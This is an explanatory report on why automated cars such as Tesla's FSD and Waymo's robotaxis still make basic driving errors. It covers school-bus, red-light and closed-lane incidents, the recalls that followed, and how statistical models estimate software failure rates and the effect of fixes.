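# Basic errors in automated driving: why they persist, how often they occur and how to model the risk

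## What is a basic driving error, and how can software fail at random?

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, brake and accelerate a car on public roads. In the United States, the two most closely watched systems belong to Tesla, which sells cars to private owners, and Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. Both handle ordinary traffic well enough for daily use, but they occasionally make mistakes that would fail a person on a driving test. Examples include running a red light, passing a school bus that has stopped to pick up children, and driving into a lane that road workers have closed.

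A *basic error* is a breach of an elementary driving rule in a situation that a competent learner driver handles. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall (a formal safety remedy, in this case a software update) because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, lists 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. All 12 cited violations still count as basic errors, because the definition does not require harm.

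Some errors are hard to classify as basic. Running a red light in plain view is clearly a basic error, and so is driving into a lane closed off by a row of cones. Failing to follow a police officer who waves traffic through against the signals is less clearly one, because following the officer is harder. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued another recall in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. People could reasonably disagree about how many of those cases a learner would have handled.

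### Supervised and driverless cars

The level of automation determines who can catch a basic error. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 4 cover the cars most relevant here.

A *supervised system* (Level 2) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches and takes over when necessary. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is one, despite its name. In October 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of FSD that covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), notes that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. In some of the incidents it describes, the car apparently stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. If the driver brakes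 in time, such an event becomes an *intervention*, a human takeover of the driving, and may never appear in the public record.

A *driverless system* (Level 4) drives without a human supervisor in the car, within set areas or conditions. Waymo's taxis are the main example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A human can therefore contribute to a driverless car's error, even though nobody in the car is there to correct it.

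Cars from the same maker can have different levels of automation. Tesla also runs a taxi service with an automated driving system, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts that fleet at about 1,000 cars. The taxis' record has to stay separate from that of privately owned Teslas with FSD.

### Why engineers say that software does not fail at random

Reliability engineers sort failures by their origin. When a part such as a wheel sensor or a power supply wears out or breaks, they call it a *random hardware failure*. Identical parts from the same batch last for different lengths of time, and nobody can predict which will fail first, but records of many such parts give a dependable average lifetime.

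Software has no parts to wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe it as pure design, so its unreliability always comes from design faults. A *systematic fault* is a flaw in design, software or training that produces a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Safety standards for road vehicles also use this distinction between systematic faults and wear.

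Waymo's school-bus fault fits the description closely. Its software had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report, a car waiting for a school bus could compute that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then move off to clear the road. The error followed from the program under those conditions. NHTSA's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another Waymo fault in similar terms. A car might enter a freeway construction zone at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone.

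In this usage, "random software failure" is a contradiction, because the exact same input either triggers a fault in a program every time or never does. The same applies to a trained neural network. Once a company has fixed the network's numerical settings and installed them in the car, the network is a program too, even though nobody wrote the faulty part by hand.

### How a deterministic program comes to have a failure rate

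Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this but still call the word "systematic" somewhat misleading. It correctly describes how a fault becomes a failure, but not the sequence of failures that a user sees over months of operation, which depends on which inputs arrive and when. Nobody knows what those inputs will be or where the remaining faults are, so any forecast of the next failure has to be a probability, even though the program is deterministic.

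We can picture every possible input to the program as a point in a very large space. For a car, one point consists of everything the cameras and other sensors register at a given moment, the program's memory of the preceding seconds and the exact timing of its computations. A fault occupies some region of that space. The fault has no effect while the car's path through the space stays outside that region, so the car can drive for years without a sign of it.

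Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, tested this picture on two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. He plotted slices of the input space around 30 known defects and found that each defect occupied a connected region rather than isolated points. Some regions were large in certain directions but rarely hit overall. One defect caused a failure on only about one in 10,000 random inputs, but its region covered a good part of the range of some variables because it depended on just one or two of them. The programs were simple, and Bishop concedes that many of the defects were big ones that developers had already caught, so they may not resemble the faults that survive into service. The result is still useful for showing how a definite flaw can stay hidden for a long time.

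The inputs to an automated car never repeat exactly on the road. A former safety adviser to the regulator writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that an automated car can handle the same stretch of road very differently depending on the time of day, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed. If the car stops correctly at a light on Monday and runs the same light on Thursday, Thursday's drive may have crossed a failure-causing region of the input space that Monday's drive narrowly missed. A driver who sees this will naturally call the failure random.

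A *random failure*, in the wider sense needed for risk modelling, is one that can be forecast only as a rate, not case by case. The term includes failures caused by worn-out sensors and by hidden software faults.

### Exposure, and one failure a day

A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of *exposure*, which can be measured in miles, hours or encounters. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and warn that a raw count of incidents also depends on the amount of use and people's readiness to report. The count may double because the software got worse, because twice as many cars were in use, or because a week of press coverage led more people to report incidents.

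A failure rate can mislead if the unit of exposure is poorly chosen. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish a failure rate per hour, which suits a system in continuous control, from a probability of failure on demand, which suits one that acts only when a certain situation arises. Stopping at red lights is closer to the second kind. Freeways have no red lights, so a company that adds freeway miles will lower its red-light failures per mile without improving its software, while its failures per red light will stay the same.

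Suppose that a car's software fails at one red light in 100,000, that the car meets one red light per city mile, and that a fleet with this software drives 100,000 city miles a day. The expected number of failures is the rate times the exposure:

(1 failure / 100,000 red lights) × (100,000 red lights / day) = 1 failure a day.

An owner of one such car who drives ten city miles a day meets 3,650 red lights in a year. The car has about a 96% chance of getting through the year without a failure, and the average wait for the first failure is 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Nearly every owner can truthfully say that their car has never run a red light, even though the fleet runs one every day. Much of the public disagreement about whether these systems "work" comes from people comparing individual owners' experience with the record of the whole fleet.

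One failure a day is an average, and the *Poisson model* describes the scatter around it. The model applies when there are many opportunities for failure, each with a small chance, and when one failure does not make the next more or less likely. If λ is the failure rate and M the exposure, the expected count is μ = λM, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, the fleet has no failures on 37% of days, one on another 37%, two on 18%, and three or more on the remaining 8%, or about 29 days a year. Chance alone produces this variation, so a day without failures is no evidence of a repair, nor is a day with three evidence that an update has made the software worse.

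### Small counts and clean records

In practice, we usually have to estimate the rate from a small number of observed failures. The FSD investigation began with six reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Even if six were the complete count of such crashes over some period, it would be only one draw from a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean.

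For a count of six crashes, the standard 95% interval for the mean runs from 2.2 to 13.1. The lower end is the mean at which six or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the mean at which six or fewer would have that chance. The count alone therefore leaves the underlying rate uncertain by a factor of almost six. With 100 crashes, the interval would run from 81 to 122, a factor of 1.5. The interval accounts only for chance, not for unreported crashes or the missing exposure data. Its relative width would be the same for six crashes per million red lights as for six per billion.

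A record with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the chance of failure at each encounter is λ, Bishop gives the probability of surviving n encounters in a row as (1 − λ)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n for small λ, because ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. By this *rule of three*, M miles without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/M on the failure rate per mile. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%.

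The owner whose car has handled 3,650 red lights without a failure can therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,200. The true rate in the example was 1 in 100,000, so after a year without failures the owner still can't distinguish that car from one that fails about 80 times as often.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is t₀/(t + t₀). After a failure-free period, the probability that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free is therefore one half. The same assumption gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t₀, so the two methods agree here. An observer can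 claim more than this only with good prior evidence from another source.

### Does "random" hide a cause?

A serious objection to calling these failures random is that every one of them had a cause. Waymo's cars passed school buses because a particular software release changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users, and that change interacted with an older feature. Engineers who looked into it found the problem within weeks. On this view, talk of randomness makes a repairable defect seem unavoidable, and a company that spoke of a "residual rate" of passing school buses might have left the flaw in place.

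A deterministic fault can still have a failure rate, because the rate describes what people know about the fault. The dates in the recall report illustrate this. When the first known event took place on 22 September 2025, nobody at Waymo knew of the fault, and the best available forecast of further failures would have been a rate. In October the engineers identified the behaviour, and from then on they could say under what conditions a car would move off too early. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix across the fleet. The fault was equally deterministic on all of those dates, but the sensible way to forecast failures changed as the engineers learned more. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that anyone who knew which future inputs would produce a failure could use that knowledge to remove the fault.

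A risk model needs the *residual failure rate*, the rate that remains after training, testing and known fixes. It comes from faults that nobody has found yet, some of which may be very hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A thousand such faults would together cause a failure about every five years of running time, and a large fleet accumulates running time quickly.

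The reply seems right about forecasting, but the objection still holds as a warning about conduct. A low failure rate is no reason to stop looking for causes, and a company should not count a fault it already understands as part of an unexplained remainder. Some software safety engineers go further and doubt that anyone can estimate such rates well enough to rely on them. Their doubt is most justified when future driving differs from the driving that produced the data.

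### When the rate does not stay constant

The simplest way for the rate to change is a new release. Waymo's cars had the feature for making way for buses before August 2025, but according to the recall report, the error appeared only with the release of 20 August. Miles driven on earlier versions gave no information about this fault, because it did not yet exist. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may also introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that confidence in the fix seems to come only from running the new version for a long time without trouble. Strictly, the count for the rule of three starts again at each release. Companies that update often can fairly argue that this is harsh, since most of the program stays the same from one version to the next. The Poisson formula cannot determine how much credit the old miles deserve, so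 that has to be a judgement.

A car's failure rate can change in a new city even if its software does not. Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment. Suppose a car fails at one in 100,000 ordinary red lights but at one in 1,000 with an unusual mounting. If 1% of the lights in its home city are unusual, its overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. In a city where 5% are unusual, the rate triples to about 6 in 100,000. The article in IEEE Spectrum gives a similar example, in which a fleet that learned to detect one city's buses moves to a city with different ones. A model can account for such changes by keeping a separate rate for each condition and multiplying each by its own exposure, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. Its estimate will be wrong if it applies the home city's average rate to the new city.

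Failures also cluster in particular places. The FSD investigation found that several of the reported incidents had occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. Cars running the same software receive much the same input at such a junction, so their failures are not independent and the Poisson interval is too narrow. If six crashes happened at three bad junctions, two at each, the independent count would be three, and the interval for the expected number of crashes would be about 1.2 to 17.5 instead of 2.2 to 13.1.

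Bishop found clustering on a much shorter time scale. When he fed his reactor programs unrelated random inputs, the time between failures fit a constant rate. When he let the inputs drift in small steps, as they do in most real-time control, the chance of failure was highest just after a failure and fell as the program kept working, because a program that has just left a faulty region is still close to it. A car's camera images also change little from one frame to the next. Thousands of correctly read frames during one wait at a red light are therefore nowhere near thousands of independent successes, and it makes more sense to measure exposure in red lights than in frames. Even then, a commuter who passes the same 20 lights every day for a year passes 7,300 lights but tests far fewer distinct situations.

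## Which basic errors keep being reported, and do software fixes end them?

Most of the basic errors on public record since 2025 fall into a few groups. Teslas with FSD engaged have entered junctions on red and crossed into oncoming lanes. Waymo's taxis have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes. Waymo twice changed its software, and the same kind of error came back both times.

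The evidence on Waymo is stronger than the evidence on Tesla. Waymo owns its cars and has filed recall reports that give the dates of its faults and fixes. The main public source on Tesla is an open NHTSA investigation that started from owners' complaints, crash reports and news stories, many of which are still allegations.

### Red lights and wrong lanes in Teslas

NHTSA opened the FSD investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Of the reports, 44 were complaints from the public. The other 14 came from the media and from filings under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

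Red lights were one of the two most common subjects. Besides the six crashes, four of which injured someone, NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report. Some alleged that the car had not stopped fully or had not stayed stopped, while others may have concerned only the car's screen showing the wrong light colour.

The other common complaint was driving on the wrong side of the road, with 22 reports. These described cars that entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Eleven reports described a car that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for through traffic. The groups overlap because some complaints alleged more than one violation.

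The total had grown to 80 by 3 December 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the order and four media reports. Complaints had risen by 18 in eight weeks, and crash reports by only three. People complain voluntarily, and news of an investigation encourages them to, so the growth in complaints is weak evidence that the cars were getting worse. Some of the new complaints may also describe drives from before October.

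In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for information needed to judge its fixes. It requested the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged and a list of every relevant change to the system, with the expected or actual reduction in violations. For each change, Tesla had to state whether it planned a recall and, if not, why not. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

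PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. A recall could follow if NHTSA finds a safety risk (Insurance Journal, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case, upgraded it or obtained a recall by the end of November 2026.

The opening document mentions one fix, at the junction in Joppa, Maryland, but does not describe it. If Tesla corrected its map of that junction, the fix would do little for other junctions, but a change to how the software reads such signals could help in many places. NHTSA later asked which version of the map data applied at each incident location, which may help to distinguish map fixes from software changes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fix worked even at Joppa without a count of violations there since it was made.

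### Poor visibility, railway crossings and stop signs

A separate investigation covers how FSD performs when conditions such as glare or dust reduce camera visibility. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the more detailed second stage. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA lists seven crash reports for this investigation, none of which is among the 11 listed when PE25012 opened.

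This evidence is stronger than complaints because NHTSA examined data from the crashes. The agency still calls the result a concern about FSD and has not declared a defect. These errors are also less clearly basic than the red-light errors. Low sun troubles learner drivers too, although a learner who can't see the road usually knows it and slows down.

NHTSA's documents establish less about railway crossings. In October 2025 NHTSA named crossings as a place where the same behaviour might arise, and in December it added violations at crossings to its definition of the alleged defect. It asked Tesla to mark any incident that had happened at a crossing, but gave no count of its own. The definition also covers traffic signs in general, without naming stop signs. Owners who describe failures at crossings or stop signs may well be right, but these two documents do not confirm their accounts.

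The claim that Tesla's own taxis speed in active school zones has a similar status. It comes from a petition that NHTSA was still reviewing in October 2026, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

### Waymo and stopped school buses

The school-bus case has the fullest record of a fix and its aftermath. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The same month, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events and traced it to the August software release. They changed the software so that cars would no longer prioritise clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus. By 17 November every affected car had the update, which also included other improvements to behaviour around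 school buses.

The update did not end the violations. Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, two months after the fix. The NTSB is investigating both incidents and similar ones in the city.

In the recalled fault, a car moved off because it computed that it was blocking the bus. On 12 January, the car drove past the bus after a remote assistant answered its query wrongly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence of events suggests that the same violation can also happen in a second way, which a correct fix for the recalled fault would not have prevented.

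On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is concealed in the public filing, although NHTSA calls the number large. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

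Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of progress, but it is hard to weigh because schools are closed for much of the summer and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited. The first known event of the original fault, in September 2025, led to no citation; Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

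### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem came back after two rounds of changes. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a planned construction zone. Five more cases followed on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing them the next day, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

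On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again. In June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June. According to NHTSA's recall report, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and involve remote staff more when a car entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

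By autumn Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three presumably involved the three taxis that Rivers says drove into an active construction zone in California, and it is unclear whether they should count as one event or three. A day later, another Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

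California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department's spokesman described the driverless freeway service as "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide the following week and filed a recall on 19 November. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company had no software remedy to offer. Its cars are staying off freeways for now.

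The incidents differ in detail. Missing a ramp-closure sign is a different mistake from seeing the cones and driving between them to avoid something else, so the June software may have fixed the faults its engineers had found while leaving others in place. Both mistakes expose road workers in a closed lane to the same danger, and the company had put the cars back on freeways with a fix that did not keep them out of closed lanes.

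### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

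This failure is closer to a basic error than most confusion over hand signals. Reading an officer's gestures is a fairly advanced skill, but the car had already stopped in response to the gesture. A learner who had just stopped for an officer would be unlikely to drive on because a van had passed between them.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, about six months after the crash. Each of the two November recalls appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Too little time has passed to judge this fix. Cars encounter officers directing traffic much less often than red lights, so even a long period without reported errors would be weak evidence that the fix works unless Waymo also published how many junctions with officers directing traffic its cars had handled.

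### Are recalls ordinary refinement?

Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in improving its product, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). The company said its November filings were meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates" closed lanes and manually controlled junctions.

The timing of several filings supports this account. Waymo had already updated the cars before the school-bus and hand-signal recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covers software that predates a November 2024 release. A recall of this kind formally records a repair, and owners do not have to take their cars to a workshop. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of safety, because a company that detects its own faults and files promptly will have more recalls than one that updates its software and files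 nothing.

The freeway recall of November 2026 is harder to describe as refinement, because a state regulator had already stopped part of the service and Waymo filed without a software repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, describes an earlier recall of cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to cross. At the time of filing, those cars had also received only a stopgap, which Waymo called an interim remedy.

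Waymo faced outside pressure in the school-bus case too. It called that recall voluntary in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Its safety board decided on the recall on 2 December 2025, more than six weeks after NHTSA had opened its investigation. On 24 November, an NHTSA official had emailed the company about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and mentioned the district's request that Waymo keep its cars off the road when buses pick up and drop off children (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had installed its fix by then, so the email cannot have prompted it. The investigation may have hastened the fix, because Waymo decided on 30 October to send it out, 13 days after the investigation opened, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. Both the investigation and the email may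 have influenced the decision to recall.

Even if every recall is ordinary refinement, that does not show that an error has ended, because engineers refine a product when it still fails. A more useful test of a fix is whether the failure rate fell afterwards.

### What more incidents after a fix can show

If an error recurs after a software fix, the fix did not end it, but it may still have lowered the failure rate. Incident counts alone cannot show whether it did, because they also depend on exposure and reporting.

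Waymo's exposure has grown. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, the school-bus recall two months later covered 3,067, and the recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488. These totals are not exactly comparable, and the number of cars is only a rough substitute for miles or for encounters with school buses, but the upward trend is clear. Reporting probably grew too, because after October 2025 school officials, journalists and investigators all had reason to watch for Waymo cars near buses.

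The length of time on each side of the fix matters even more. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. Suppose NHTSA's count of later incidents runs to the start of November 2026, which would include about nine months of school. With the same fleet and an unchanged failure rate, we would expect nine incidents after the fix for every two before it, so 82% would come after. If the actual share were 60%, there would be three later incidents for every two earlier ones, in four and a half times as much school time. The rate would have fallen by two-thirds, even though most incidents came after the fix.

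But NHTSA may have gathered most of its incidents in the first months of the investigation. If the count ended after only two school months with the new software, the same 60% would mean the rate had risen by half. "A majority" fits both cases. We would need the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period to tell the two cases apart. A breakdown by cause would also show whether the later violations came from the repaired fault returning or from other faults.

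The freeway figures have the same weakness. Waymo's June report lists 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November documents list 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If the fleet's freeway mileage had doubled in between, the rate per mile would have roughly halved. However, the 13 spring entries fell on only three dates, while the autumn incidents may have fallen on as many as nine, so the problem may have become more frequent when counted by date. The June report also refers to "other events" that it does not list, and the two filings may define an incident differently.

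Recurrence still matters to a regulator. If a company halves its failure rate per mile and doubles its mileage, road workers face as many cars in their closed lanes as before. California's stated reason for the freeway ban was that the incursions kept happening where people were working, and a lower rate per mile would not have addressed that concern. Waymo has ended these freeway errors for now by keeping its cars off freeways, but that doesn't show how the cars will behave when they return.

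## How can an automated car drive through a red light?

A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the signal, mistaken its colour or followed a signal meant for another lane. It may also have correctly identified the red light and still driven on. In a *modular* system, separate programs handle these steps and each passes its result to the next, so engineers can often find where an error began.

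Suppose a car with such a system approaches a junction at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph) and is due to go straight on. The signal for its lane is red. A green arrow next to that signal allows traffic in the neighbouring lane to turn left.

### Finding the signal and identifying its colour

The first program draws a box around each traffic signal in a camera image. This is hard at a distance because a signal lens 30 cm across and 100 metres away is five or six pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image covering 60 degrees. The detection system in *aUToLights* (2023) uses a narrow-angle camera alongside a wide-angle one.

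Low sun can wash out the camera image, and a truck can hide the signal. A less obvious problem is a signal that has lost power. In most US states, drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a program trained to find lit lamps may detect nothing, just as it would on a road without signals.

A second program takes the pixels in each box and outputs the signal's colour and any arrow. This step is fairly reliable in isolation. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a simple classifier that sorts bright pixels by hue agreed with human labels on 97.8% of 11,318 signals, and most of its errors involved yellow. In one group of 5,300 signals, it recognised 99.35% of the red ones, missing about one in 150. The classifier received the outline of each signal in advance, so these figures don't include a detector's failures to find signals.

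Human labels contain mistakes too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a red arrow that nobody had labelled and individual signals whose label changed between frames. Developers train and score their networks on such labels, so some measured errors are mistakes in the labels rather than in the network's output.

Some newer driving models describe the scene in words before they choose an action. *VLADriveBench* (2026) measured how often these descriptions gave the right colour when they mentioned a light. For red lights, the model ORION was right every time at long range but only 54% of the time at close range, where the light is much larger in the image. Another model, Alpamayo v1.5, was right 87% of the time at close range. A wrong description does not always lead to a wrong action, so these figures are not rates of running red lights.

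### Deciding which signal applies

The third program takes the list of signals and their colours and picks the signal that governs the car's planned movement. In the example, the car could detect both signals and their colours correctly, but follow the green arrow by mistake and drive through the red light.

Many systems solve this with a map. According to *TLD-READY* (2024), the open-source driving platform Apollo stores the position of each traffic signal and uses the car's estimated position to calculate where that signal should appear in the image. The method works only on mapped streets, and it needs the signals' mounting heights, which few maps include. It also needs an accurate estimate of the car's position and heading. A heading error of two degrees shifts the expected place of a signal 100 metres away by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. If a city has moved a signal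 since the street was mapped, the car may search the wrong part of the image. The system in *aUToLights* can correct for missing or extra signals in the map by estimating signal positions from the camera images.

Without a map, a program can follow a rule of thumb, such as obeying the largest and topmost signal in view. Such rules often fail at complex junctions, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025).

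*One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often methods without a stored map misjudge whether traffic signals allow the car to go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. Each method had to judge all four maneuvers for every image taken near a junction.

| Method | "Go" when the answer was "stop" | "Stop" when the answer was "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' own network | 13.7% | 4.2% |
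| General image networks trained for the task | 16–32% | 3–7% |
| Matching signals to movements by their arrows (TLD-READY) | 30% | 1.2% |
| Matching signals to lanes by a predicted road layout (two methods) | 52–57% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general-purpose model without training for the task | 1.3% | 49% |

The middle column shows the dangerous errors, where a method answered "go" when the right answer was "stop". These errors are not visible in overall accuracy. The published rates imply that "stop" was the right answer only about 24% of the time, so one of the methods that predict the road layout got 87% of all answers right even though it answered "go" in more than half of the cases that called for "stop". The benchmark also counts a movement with no signal of its own as "go", so a method that fails to connect a red signal to a lane may answer "go" by default. Nemotron almost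 never made the dangerous error, but it answered "stop" at half of all green lights, which would make a car unusable.

These error rates are per image, and a car captures many images as it approaches a light. Zou and colleagues also had to convert the rival methods' outputs into their own format, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Even so, a system can classify colour correctly 98% of the time and still be much less reliable at identifying which light applies to the car.

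### Why ten frames are not ten independent chances

A fourth program combines the results from successive frames. The system in *aUToLights* does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that weighs each new reading against the order in which signals normally change. If a single frame is read as green during a long run of reds, the model treats it as a probable error.

This would be extremely effective if errors in different frames were independent. With a 1% chance of a wrong colour in each frame, the probability of ten wrong frames in a row would be

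(0.01)^10 = 10^(−20).

An automated car can drive through a red light because its errors in successive frames are not independent. If they were, no fleet would ever see a car miss the red lamp in enough frames to drive through. But the sun that hides the lamp in one frame is still behind it in the next. *The missing link* (2021) makes the same point about an oncoming car with a reflective surface. Because the surface stays the same, a sensor that misjudges the car's position once will tend to keep doing so.

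Suppose instead that one approach in 1,000 has bad glare, and that during such an approach each frame has a 90% chance of being wrong. On all other approaches the chance is 0.91%, which keeps the average at 1% of frames. The probability of ten wrong frames in a row is now approximately

0.001 × (0.9)^10 ≈ 0.00035,

or one approach in 2,900. A majority vote over the ten frames shows the difference as well. With independent errors, six or more frames would be wrong about twice in ten billion approaches. With the glare, the vote is wrong on about one approach in 1,000, because it removes nearly all the scattered errors and almost none of those caused by glare. A vote over 100 frames would do no better. The numbers are invented, but any cause that lasts for the whole approach has this effect.

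An average error rate per frame is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how long the errors last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle ahead more often, but only until it detected that vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

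A program can cover a short gap in detection by storing what it last detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracking program drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and another five missed frames lead to a crash with a stopped car. Dropping information too soon is also dangerous at junctions, as in Waymo's crash after traffic briefly hid a police officer. But relying on old information is risky too, because a green signal can turn red while a truck hides it for four seconds.

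Recognizing a flashing red light takes several frames, because a single image shows the lamp as either red or dark. A filter designed for the sequence green, yellow, red may smooth out the flashing unless it includes flashing as a separate state.

### Choosing to stop, and braking

The planner takes the state of the signal, the car's speed and its distance from the junction, and decides whether to stop. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, set out the conditions for a signal that has just turned yellow. Let x be the distance to the junction, w its width and v the car's speed. The car can stop safely if

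B(v) ≤ x,

where B(v) is its braking distance. It can go on safely, provided the road beyond is clear, if

T(v, x) ≤ t_y and T(v, x + w) ≤ t_y + t_r.

Here T is the time needed to cover a distance, t_y is the length of the yellow phase and t_r is how long every signal at the junction stays red. The car must enter before its signal turns red and leave before the crossing traffic gets a green light.

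A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 37.5 metres to stop. At constant speed, it covers 45 metres during a three-second yellow phase. (It could clear a 20-metre-wide junction before a two-second all-red period ends from up to 55 metres away, so that condition does not reduce the 45-metre limit.) If the car is between 37.5 and 45 metres away when the light turns yellow, it can safely stop or enter on yellow. Each tenth of a second between the light changing and the car starting to brake adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance, so a delay of half a second uses up the whole margin. With a longer delay, there are distances from which the car can neither stop without braking harder nor enter on yellow.

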